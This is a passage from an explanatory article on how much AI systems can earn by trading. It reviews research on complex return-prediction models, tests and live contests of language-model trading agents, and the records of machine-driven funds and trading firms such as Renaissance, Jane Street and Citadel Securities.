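where *σ*² is the variance of the unpredictable part of returns and *γ* is the number of signals per observation, when that number is above one. With 1.1 signals per observation, the extra error is ten times the variance of the noise. With 1,000, as in the disputed study, it is a thousandth of it. The model spreads its bets over so many useless signals that they nearly cancel, and what remains is close to the average past return.

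Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that the model's forecast is instead a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, with more weight on months in which the 15 variables looked like they do now. Variables such as dividends relative to prices change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent. The model therefore amounts to a momentum strategy, which assumes that recent returns will continue, and it takes smaller positions when the variables are volatile. Nagel reproduced most of its performance with a simple rule that does the same.

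He then tested whether the model had learned from the data that momentum is profitable. He altered the historical returns so that gains tended to reverse, and the model still bet on momentum and lost money. When he replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that had the same persistence and volatility but little of their predictive content, performance barely changed. He concludes that the strategy worked because momentum happened to be profitable over the period.

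Guo and colleagues found the same weakness by another route. The original model had no intercept, the constant that lets a regression predict the average return when the signals have nothing to add. With an intercept, and with the signals measured as deviations from their averages, the 12,000-signal model almost duplicated a strategy that sizes its bet by the average return of the past 12 months. These are the annual Sharpe ratios, using the amount of shrinkage that the original study preferred:

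| Period | Holding the market | Betting on the past 12 months' average | 12,000 signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The model was also much simpler than it looked. When the researchers used past data to set how strongly to shrink the coefficients towards zero, the model typically had only the flexibility of an ordinary regression with two or three coefficients. In nearly half of all months, this method led to the strongest shrinkage available. The researchers also paired the returns with signals from other periods chosen at random, and about two thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original.

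In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, and discuss how large models learn from small samples. Defenders also say they deliberately left out the intercept to keep the model from just learning momentum. They add that a simple rule derived from a complex model's behaviour is a summary of what that model found. Nagel's rule might be such a summary, but his reversal test is hard to explain that way, because a model that had learned about momentum from the data should have changed its predictions when the momentum was gone.

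The idea looks more promising when applied to choosing among thousands of companies. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) generated a huge number of candidate signals from companies' characteristics, then kept at most as many as there were past observations. Portfolios that spread their money over all the candidates stopped improving once the list reached a certain size. The selective portfolios kept improving as the list grew, and eventually overtook them. On this evidence, a large model helps by allowing a wider search for a few signals that work. Nagel also accepts that data on many stocks might make up for a short history, though he expects some of the same mechanical momentum to appear.

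The critics have the better case on timing the whole market with 12 months of data, because the version with an intercept has done worse than holding the market since 1975. Whether machine learning can choose among companies is less settled, and most of an AI's trades would involve that choice.

### What limits any forecaster

A random forest's R² shows only what that model could find, and a more capable AI might find more. But it would still have only one history of the stock market to learn from. A researcher needs about 930 months of data, or 78 years, to distinguish a monthly R² of 0.43% from zero by the usual standard. Using daily prices doesn't help much when the predictor takes years to change.

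Good theory can partly make up for missing data. In the early 1930s, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which ought to have signalled high returns ahead. A regression on the data available then gave the opposite forecast, because a short sample had produced a coefficient with the wrong sign. Campbell and Thompson improved many forecasts just by ruling out coefficients that made no economic sense. This may be where better reasoning would help most, because if an AI understood companies and investors better than any economist does, it could rule out far more possibilities and so learn more from the same 78 years of data.

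The relationships a model has learned may then stop holding. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) examines what happens when the link between signals and returns changes after training, and finds that the results of a market-timing strategy like the disputed one depended heavily on the period. Recent data are more relevant but scarce, and the more plentiful old data may describe a market that no longer exists. It is also hard to tell when a relationship has broken, because even a variable with a real and stable link to returns is quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period, as Campbell and Thompson showed in an earlier version of *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*.

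Some news is also random as far as anyone can tell in advance. In the earlier example of a drug company awaiting trial results, the trader who rightly put the chance of success at 40% had a very large edge but an R² of only about 9%, because the price change still depended mostly on the trial's outcome. If an AI had data that justified raising that chance to 90%, the R² would be 82%. The highest achievable R² therefore depends on how much of the future can be predicted from data that someone could collect, which no one knows. We can't find out from existing models, because their failures may be due to either real unpredictability or flaws in the models.

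Unlike the weather, share prices also respond to forecasts. Even Kelly, who defends large models, told Institutional Investor in *AQR Experiments With GPT to Improve Returns* that market efficiency "eliminates the predictability in returns." Other traders' behaviour is much easier to predict than prices are. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained simple models on American fund managers' past trades and correctly predicted 71% of their decisions to buy, sell or hold. But decisions that a simple model can imitate seem to earn little. Over the next quarter, the shares in which managers' trades were hardest to predict beat those in which they were easiest to predict by an annualised 4.24%.

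Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, estimated how much informed traders gain from their forecasts by using high-frequency data on American shares to measure how much uninformed traders lose to them. They assumed, as Kyle does, that market makers break even. The losses averaged about $3.5 million a year per stock and totaled 0.04% of the market's value. At the same rate, the world's $152 trillion of listed shares would yield about $61 billion a year, shared among all informed traders. This estimate reflects what traders know now. In Kyle's model, a trader who knows more about a share's value earns proportionately more from the same uninformed orders, so a much better forecaster could increase the total for as long as the uninformed traders kept trading.

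## What language-model agents have earned in tests and live markets

Random forests and small neural networks only forecast returns, and researchers then decide how to trade on the forecasts. An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to buy and sell, then makes the trades itself. It can read headlines as well as prices, which makes it the closest existing thing to the AI trader that the forum commenters imagined. Many published agents have beaten the market in tests on historical data. However, more careful tests have found little skill behind such results, and most agents trading with real funds in public contests have lost money.

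### One decision, step by step

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple agent on 56 of the largest American companies. It makes a decision after the market closes on every fifth trading day:

1. The program writes a prompt, the text it sends to the model. The prompt describes the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and each company's recent price changes, with up to three headlines per company from the last 72 hours.
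2. The model replies with a list of orders, such as putting 8% of the account into one company and selling half of the holding in another. An empty list means no trades.
3. The program checks the orders against the account's rules. The agent can't sell short, hold more than ten companies, or place an order larger than 1% of a share's daily volume.
4. A simulated broker fills the orders at the next morning's opening price and charges for trading, including price impact under the square-root law.

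Other designs add components around the model. FinMem stores past events for the model to recall, and TradingAgents splits the work among an analyst, a trader and a risk manager, all of them language models. In live trading, the program sends orders to a real broker or exchange. A historical test uses recorded prices and headlines instead, and it is easy to give the agent information it could not have had at the time.

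### Why good historical results often fail

Matching headlines to prices by calendar date creates another form of look-ahead leakage. Suppose a company publishes excellent results at 16:05 in New York, five minutes after its shares closed at $100, and the shares open at $105 the next morning. A test that matches by date lets the agent read the results and still buy at $100.

Wang measured the effect with a rule that needs no language model. It buys a share for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and shorts the share after the opposite news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade on data from 2026. When Wang withheld each headline until the minute it was published and traded at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on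 these appeared to earn 103 basis points each under date matching, but lost 8.3 with the correct timing. The apparent edge of 32 basis points, produced by matching headlines by date, is eight times the edge in the earlier example of an AI whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.02 with returns.

Such leaks are easy to miss. Wang's check replays an agent's recorded decisions in a market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, information has leaked from the future. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. When the chosen days were at fixed points in each period, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because the agent traded on none of those days. It caught all 48 when the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded.

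Correct timestamps don't make a test fair if the model's training data includes what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, whether individual shares had risen or fallen over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It was right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared trading agents' performance before and after their model's training data ended. It tested five published designs on GPT-4o, whose data ended in October 2023, in two half-year periods when the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. Even a 72% fall leaves a gain, so the paper's claim that returns collapsed to "a statistical zero" goes further than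 these figures. But some of the remaining gain probably took no skill, because the market also rose.

They also altered the evidence the agents saw, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing prices with a random series. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some of those predictions may have rested on evidence the researchers left alone, but an agent that analysed its inputs ought to change its predictions more often. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes a similar failure in a graduate finance class at the University of Texas. One group's strategy "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly, then failed on dates just after the model's training cutoff.

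Testers can hide company names and dates, but an agent that sees them does not always benefit from its memory. When Wang compared 43 pairs of runs with and without real names, the named runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents held more stock. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with names, even though it remembered 2022 well. So a reader can't assume that the 50% drop among the GPT-4o agents applies to every historical result.

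Even in a test free of leaks, returns that come from market exposure can be mistaken for skill. Wang's 56 companies are among today's largest, so they are past winners. An equal investment in each returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An agent that picked stocks at random from this list would probably have appeared skilled.

### Six models in three American markets

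Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, deals with these problems together. It covers the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Agents played each period both named and blind, with labels in place of company names and dates. Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. These are the average returns in the blind runs, with two simple alternatives:

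| Trader | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

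All six models beat the index in 2022, but on average they had only 44% of their money in shares, and holding cash reduces losses in a falling market. Their timing was poor in 2020. They had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% when it reached its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang then removed the return that each run's exposure to the market, small companies, growth and momentum would have earned, leaving its alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their size. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of daily returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an alpha had to reach about 14% to pass the test. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It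 was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents are unlikely to have had even a small positive alpha on average.

The individual trades allow a more precise estimate. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the agents' choices trailed the S&P 500 fund by 0.10% over the next five trading days, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. Even the top of that range is below the benchmark's minimum charge of 0.10% for buying and reselling a share. Wang also replaced each share with a random one from the same industry group on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices, and the agents averaged the 54th.

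The agents that traded regularly preferred companies with good news, but the benchmark's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the next week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines from two of the models, their returns changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7, so the headlines had no measurable benefit for returns. The models' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines. However, giving agents headlines about the wrong company made no measurable difference to that loss, so they don't seem to have limited it by understanding the news.

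When Wang used GPT-5.6 Luna only to score the tone of the headlines, its scores did correlate with the next day's returns. The correlation of 0.021 was statistically significant and almost exactly the same as in the earlier example of an AI making 125,000 small bets a year. Trading costs were again the obstacle, because the top-ranked shares changed so often that paying 2.7 basis points each way would have used up the profit.

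Trading quickly on news might help, but there is too little data to tell. For ten companies that are often in the news, Wang estimated that a trader who acted an hour after a headline about earnings or company forecasts would have made 0.41% after costs by the next day's close. That would be a large gain if it were real, but its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.1, and researchers usually look for about 2.

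The agents were much better at following instructions. A rule in the prompt to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky cut GPT-5.6 Luna's shareholdings by 30 percentage points, but did not improve its choice of shares.

### Beating the Chinese index without picking shares well

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. In their benchmark, KTD-Fin, the agents could look up prices and statistics calculated from them, but saw no news, company names or dates. When the researchers asked ten models to identify the hidden companies and dates, the best attempt got both roughly right in only 1.5% of cases.

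Between January 2024 and April 2026, five of the ten agents beat the index, which gained 36.9%. The best gained 85.3%, which would have made an impressive headline. Zhu and colleagues then estimated, for each day, how much Chinese shares had risen together and how much nine styles had paid, such as buying volatile shares or recent winners. They attributed the rest to stock-picking:

| Model | Total return | From the market | From styles | From stock-picking |
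| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. They don't add up to the total return in the first column, partly because they are averages across each model's runs, while the total return is for the median run. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten models whose stock-picking did not lose money.

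This method doesn't measure skill at choosing an investment style shortly before it does well. But the best and worst agents had broadly similar styles, favouring volatile shares that had been rising, which looks more like a shared habit than a set of forecasts. The four worst stock-pickers also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others.

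A much simpler tool did as well as the best agent. One of the conventional forecasting models that Zhu and colleagues trained on earlier Chinese prices gained 86.6%. Its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

### Contests with real money

Live trading tests models on prices they could not have seen in training. In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six well-known models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. Four lost money, including OpenAI's model, which lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The winner, a Qwen model from Alibaba, gained about 22% and made only 43 trades, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

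Nof1 then ran contests in crypto tokens that track the prices of American technology stocks. Eight models each entered four contests with different instructions, such as to trade defensively or to use high leverage (a lot of borrowed money). ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable after two weeks, and that the models together lost roughly $107,000 of their $320,000 in capital.

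Frequent trading probably explains part of the loss. In the contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best of all 32 results, while Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions. At a hypothetical cost of 0.05% of the account per trade, 158 trades would use up about 8% of the money and 1,418 about half.

Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 and found that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

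*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest record, which comes from two groups of agents that DX Research Group ran for its users. In the first group, 3,505 accounts traded real money in 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, for three weeks in February and March 2026. About 16% made a profit, and the median account lost roughly half its money. These results are weak evidence about trading shares because each trade cost 2.3%. At that rate, 30 trades of the whole account would use up half of it even without any bad forecasts.

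The second group, which ran from June to August, is more informative about the agents' decisions. Several hundred agents traded crypto contracts at live prices, mostly in simulated accounts. Even without fees, they would have lost a combined $148,000. In the final days of the study, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human customers of the same exchange. But the sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so its traders may have been unusually good.

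Many of these losses occurred because the agents managed their positions badly. Their median leverage was five times their stake in both calm and volatile markets. About 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 39 basis points per position, but the agents still would not have been profitable.

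A stronger model did not do measurably better in one test. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 recorded situations and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available one. The average shortfalls were between 2.63% and 2.64%, too close to tell apart, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the others. The situations came from seven days of crypto trading, and more intelligence may not help much when the prompt contains little information about the next few hours.

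*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight models trade options in a replay of 2025, so despite the name, no real money was involved. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. It usually loses value as that date approaches, so an agent can predict the share's direction correctly and still lose money. Every model's median result was a loss, both in bets on company earnings and in options that expired the same day. Three models had slightly positive average returns on same-day options, but these disappeared when the researchers charged a realistic bid-ask spread.

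The models also used options to protect shares they held, and all eight earned less than they would have by just holding the shares. This is a weaker criticism, because such protection costs money and seven of the eight did reduce their worst losses.

### An account that beat the index

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. In its system, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads company and economic news and passes scores to a set of portfolio rules. The system's simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%.

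But the account ran for the whole period on fixed fallback rules, not the language model's decisions. The researchers had written these rules for occasions when the model gave no usable answer. Under them, the account bought shares in about ten companies whose prices had risen most over the previous one to three months, a concentrated bet on momentum. At one point, the account had fallen 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

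Jia and colleagues also replayed the period with the model switched on. Returns ranged from 55.5% to 58.7% whether the model had no role, scored the news, or also decided how much cash to hold. Always keeping 5% in cash did about as well as letting the model decide. The replay's returns deserve caution too, because the replay beat the actual account by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates.

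### How long luck can pass for skill

Even if a language model had run that account, five and a half months would have been too short to judge it. Suppose a trader's true Sharpe ratio is *S* a year, and the returns in different periods are independent. After *T* years, the average return above cash has a standard error equal to the annual volatility divided by √*T*, so the expected t-statistic is

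t = S × √T

Setting *t* to 2, the usual standard, gives

T = 4 / S²

A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 4 / 0.25 = 16 years. About half of such traders will still fall short then, because 2 is only the average result. A trader with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and one with a ratio of 2 needs one year. An agent would need a ratio of about 10 to reach the standard in two weeks of trading, as in the second Alpha Arena contest.

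The same formula works for alpha if *S* is the information ratio. A typical one-year run in Wang's benchmark has a standard error of 7.2 points, so confirming a true alpha of 2% a year would take about 52 years.

Singling out the winner after a contest makes luck harder to rule out. If 32 traders with no skill place independent bets, the best of them will have a t-statistic of about 2 on average, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is true however long the contest lasts.

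Running a model many times removes only some of the luck. When two of Wang's runs differed only in the random seed, their returns were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed sets the labels that replace company names in blind runs. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by about as much, partly because a model's answers vary by chance. For comparison, the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. More runs would average out the randomness of the answers, but they would all trade in the same market, so they can't show whether a strategy suited that market by chance. Judging thousands of single trades, as Wang did, provides more evidence from the same year.

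The arithmetic also means that a huge edge would show up quickly. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 5 would need about two months to reveal it, and one who earned a steady 2% a day would need only days. The tests so far can't rule out that some agents have a small edge, but they do rule out that these agents have one close to what the forum commenter imagined.

### What these agents lacked

Most of these agents were poorly equipped compared with a professional trader. Wang's were mostly small and mid-sized models that were given public prices and headlines, traded once a week, and had no tools or long-term memory. They traded 56 of the most closely watched companies in the world, while prices of smaller companies tend to adjust to news more slowly. Zhu and colleagues used larger models but gave them only price data. None of the agents had a proprietary signal, such as card-spending data or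 a forecasting model of its own.

None of these trading results comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Nof1 plans a second season with web searches, longer reasoning and its own models, but had not started it by 27 November, according to 新浪网. A more capable model could not profit from a price move that was over before it read the headline. It might still draw conclusions from the headline that other traders had missed, but the existing tests provide little evidence about that.

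Some evidence suggests that models can forecast company earnings better than they trade. Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by language models, tested how well ten models predict the direction of earnings estimates. ThinkAdvisor reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. However, a trader gains nothing from a correct earnings forecast if the share price already reflects it.

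The public record may also leave out profitable agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the trading bots he follows has shown a lasting edge, but that outsiders would not hear about a successful one for some time because its owner would make more money trading with it than publicizing it. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, which could give them proprietary research and faster, cheaper trading.

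## What machine-driven funds and trading firms have earned

A few firms have traded by machine for decades, with their own data, low costs and plenty of borrowed money. Enough of their results have become public to give a rough idea of how much an AI trader could earn.

### Renaissance's Medallion fund

Medallion, the main fund of Renaissance Technologies, uses computers to search past prices for patterns that predict short-term moves. Before fees, it averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). At those returns, $100 would have grown to about $399 million, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. The compound rate was about 63%, lower than the 66% average because a simple average overstates growth when returns vary.

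The fund's average annual return after fees was 39% from 1988 to 2021, Institutional Investor reports. Renaissance eventually charged 5% of assets and 44% of profits, according to Fortune (2024). Only employees can invest now, so the return before fees is the better guide to what the trading earns.

Exposure to the market can't explain Medallion's record. Bradford Cornell, the finance professor in Whyte's title, imagined an investor who knew in advance whether shares would beat Treasury bills each month and always held the better of the two. That investor would have turned $100 into $331,288, less than a thousandth of Medallion's total.

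Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that its Medallion fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. Luck is very unlikely to explain that rate over so many trades, even if many of them were not independent, though Kling, in Econlib, allows that Renaissance may have had an unusual streak of luck.

Borrowing turned this small edge into a large return. Gregory Zuckerman, the journalist whose 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* made the returns public, told Whyte that people overlook Medallion's "ample and cheap leverage". According to the book, the fund could hold about $12.50 of investments for each dollar of its own. If it always borrowed that much, a 66% return on its own money would be about 5.3% a year on its investments, ignoring interest on the loans. That is about 0.02% a day, a hundredth of the 2% the forum commenter imagined.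 Even with the borrowing, Medallion made only about 0.2% a day.

Medallion also stopped growing. Simons, the founder, found that returns suffered when the fund got too large, so he closed it to new money in 1993 and removed the last outside investors in 2005. Renaissance pays out the profits each year and keeps the fund at around $10 billion. A 66% return on that is about $6.6 billion a year. If the fund could have reinvested all its profits at its compound rate, $10 billion would have grown larger than the world's stock markets in about 20 years.

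This record is hard for sceptics to explain, since the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis says that nobody can profit predictably from past prices. Kling answers that a market can be mostly efficient if its errors are small and brief, an argument he credits to Alan Marcus of Boston College. Two basis points a day is small. Sceptics can also point out that several rivals failed to copy Medallion, so a newcomer should not expect the same success.

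Medallion supports the optimists' view that a machine-driven trader can beat nearly everyone else for three decades, but not their hope that its gains can compound without limit. Its owners had every reason to put more money into such a successful fund but decided against it, as one would expect if trading on an opportunity uses it up.

### The funds Renaissance runs for everyone else

Renaissance opened separate funds for outside investors. The largest, Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), managed nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020. It aims to beat the S&P 500 with a beta of 0.4 or less, and its expected long-term leverage is about 2.5 to 1, according to Institutional Investor. If Medallion's strategy had worked as well with $36 billion, it would have made about $24 billion a year, and Renaissance would have had little reason to use a different strategy for outsiders.

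The gap was widest in 2020, when Medallion gained 76% and the three public funds had their worst year ever. The Wealth Advisor's *Renaissance Suffers $11 Billion Exodus With Meager Quant Returns* reports that clients withdrew, or asked to withdraw, $11 billion between December 2020 and June 2021. RIEF later recovered and gained 22.7% in 2024. *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that RIEF lost 14.4% in October 2025 and gained 12.65% in November, which left it up 2.34% for the year.

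The public funds are better than a comparison with Medallion suggests. RIEF gained 8.5% in 2018, far less than Medallion's 76%, but the S&P 500 lost about 4% that year. A fund with a beta of 0.4 should have roughly broken even, so RIEF probably earned an alpha of eight or nine points. It hasn't done so reliably, however. The same firm, with the same kind of staff and computers, gets a far less steady return when it manages more money and holds its positions for longer.

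### Hedge funds that describe themselves as AI-driven

Medallion is well known because it succeeded, so a broader sample is a better guide to what a typical AI fund earns. Chen, Sialm and Xu examined 7,896 American hedge funds in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2026). They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned specific AI techniques for predicting prices or generating trading signals, which excluded funds that used AI only to reduce office work. They also had a language model sort more than 116,000 regulatory filings by how the adviser used AI, and checked which firms were advertising for AI staff.

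Before 2017, the AI-driven funds beat the others by about 50 basis points a month, or 6% a year. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, even for early adopters of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), NBER's summary of the study, reports that the monthly advantage shrank by about six basis points a year on average.

A fund might do well because it belongs to a good firm, whether or not it uses AI, so the researchers compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same adviser. They found the AI-driven ones ahead by about 35 basis points a month. This is the more convincing comparison, although an adviser may also give its AI fund the best staff.

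The AI-driven funds did not move together much. The average correlation between two of them was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds, so the AI-driven funds don't seem to have shared one strategy.

The funds in the study together managed only about $12 billion in 2024. Even at their early advantage of 6% a year, they would gain $720 million from it, roughly a ninth of what Medallion makes in an average year. The study probably misses some of the best machine traders, because funds choose whether to report to the databases that researchers use, and a fund closed to outsiders has no reason to advertise. It is also weaker evidence about picking shares than the label suggests, because most of the money was in funds that bet on broad movements in currencies, interest rates, commodities and share indexes.

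### Funds that trade the way ChatGPT would

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, looked for AI in what funds bought and sold. Large American investment firms must report their shareholdings every quarter, and the changes between reports show roughly what they traded. The researchers first measured how well ordinary financial variables explained each firm's trades. They then had ChatGPT read companies' conference calls with analysts, and added its answers:

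reliance on generative AI = R² with ChatGPT's answers − R² without them

If financial variables explain 20% of the variation in a firm's trades and adding ChatGPT's answers raises that to 23%, the firm's measured reliance on ChatGPT is three percentage points.

By this measure, 21% of hedge fund firms were using generative AI in 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Firms that relied on it more also earned more, with annual alpha 2 to 4 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of reliance than at the 25th. Trades in line with ChatGPT returned an average of 2.57% over a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that went against it.

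Nobody observed these funds using ChatGPT, so the measure could reflect something else. An analyst who listens carefully to the same conference calls will often reach the same conclusions. The 2022 figure is a little suspicious because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, though programmers could use the underlying model from March. In the study's favour, the link between reliance and returns grew stronger after the technology arrived, and fund managers' answers to the researchers' survey broadly matched the measure.

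The gains went to large, established hedge fund firms that traded actively, and they were much bigger at firms that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT existed. Small or young hedge fund firms gained nothing measurable from the same tool, and neither did other institutions, such as mutual fund companies. So a cheap model did not equalize firms' results, at least at first, which fits Simonian's expectation that firms with better data and systems would extend their lead.

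Chen and colleagues found that the advantage of AI had vanished by 2017, while Sheng and colleagues found a new one after 2022. Both can be right because they studied different uses of AI. The funds in the first study mostly used machine learning to forecast broad markets, and the second study was about language models that read about individual companies. The comparison groups differ too. By 2024, more than half of hedge fund firms may have been using generative AI, and few of them would have called themselves AI-driven. Funds that used the label would then be competing with many unlabelled funds that had similar tools, so the two groups could earn the same returns even if AI helped both.

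Neither study suggests that AI produced returns close to Medallion's. An extra 2 to 4% a year is worth a lot to a fund with billions of dollars, but one month of losses could obscure it.

### Firms that earn from speed and market making

Jane Street, a market maker with about 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That was 11% more than its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan Chase. Jane Street then made $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land.

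Jane Street's trading revenue includes gains on early stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, as well as income from making markets. In July 2026 the firm lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in roughly a decade, partly on Asian shares and partly on its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that it had still made more than $40 billion for the year by mid-August. A firm that earned only the gap between bid and ask would not lose $15 billion in a month, so the revenue figure overstates what Jane Street's fast trading earns. But one of its partners wrote to colleagues after the loss that the short-term strategies seemed "more profitable than ever".

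Citadel Securities is a clearer example. It had a record $12.2 billion in trading revenue in 2025 and earned about $6.5 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 alone, its trading revenue was $7.3 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and its net profit was $3.3 billion. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* attributes the increase to volatile markets.

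Some of these firms' profits come from races to trade on price changes. Suppose the price of an S&P 500 future jumps. For a moment, an index fund that tracks the S&P 500 is still on offer at the old price, and the first trader to buy it makes a nearly certain profit. The market makers who posted those offers race to cancel them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) measured these races using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show who lost each race as well as who won.

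They found about one race a minute in each large British share, most commonly lasting five to ten millionths of a second. Each race was worth very little, but races made up about a fifth of trading. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets, or roughly half a basis point of the value traded. If the rate has held, it would be about $10 billion on the $204 trillion of shares traded in 2025.

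A language model that needs seconds to answer can't take part in a race that is over in microseconds. It could help write a program fast enough to take part, but that program would compete with those of specialists. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses in the London data.

### How much there is to win

These figures can't be added up exactly, because some are revenue and some are profit, but they give an idea of the scale:

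| Firm or fund | Amount a year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | Revenue in 2025, including gains on investments |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | Revenue in 2025 |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | Revenue in 2025 |
| Medallion | $6.6 billion | Average return before fees on $10 billion |
| Virtu | $4.8 billion | Four times its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |

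Hedgeweek reports the figure for Hudson River Trading, another high-speed firm, and *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026) gives the one for Virtu, a listed market maker. The five figures total about $75 billion. That total already includes the profits from races, since these are the kinds of firms that win them.

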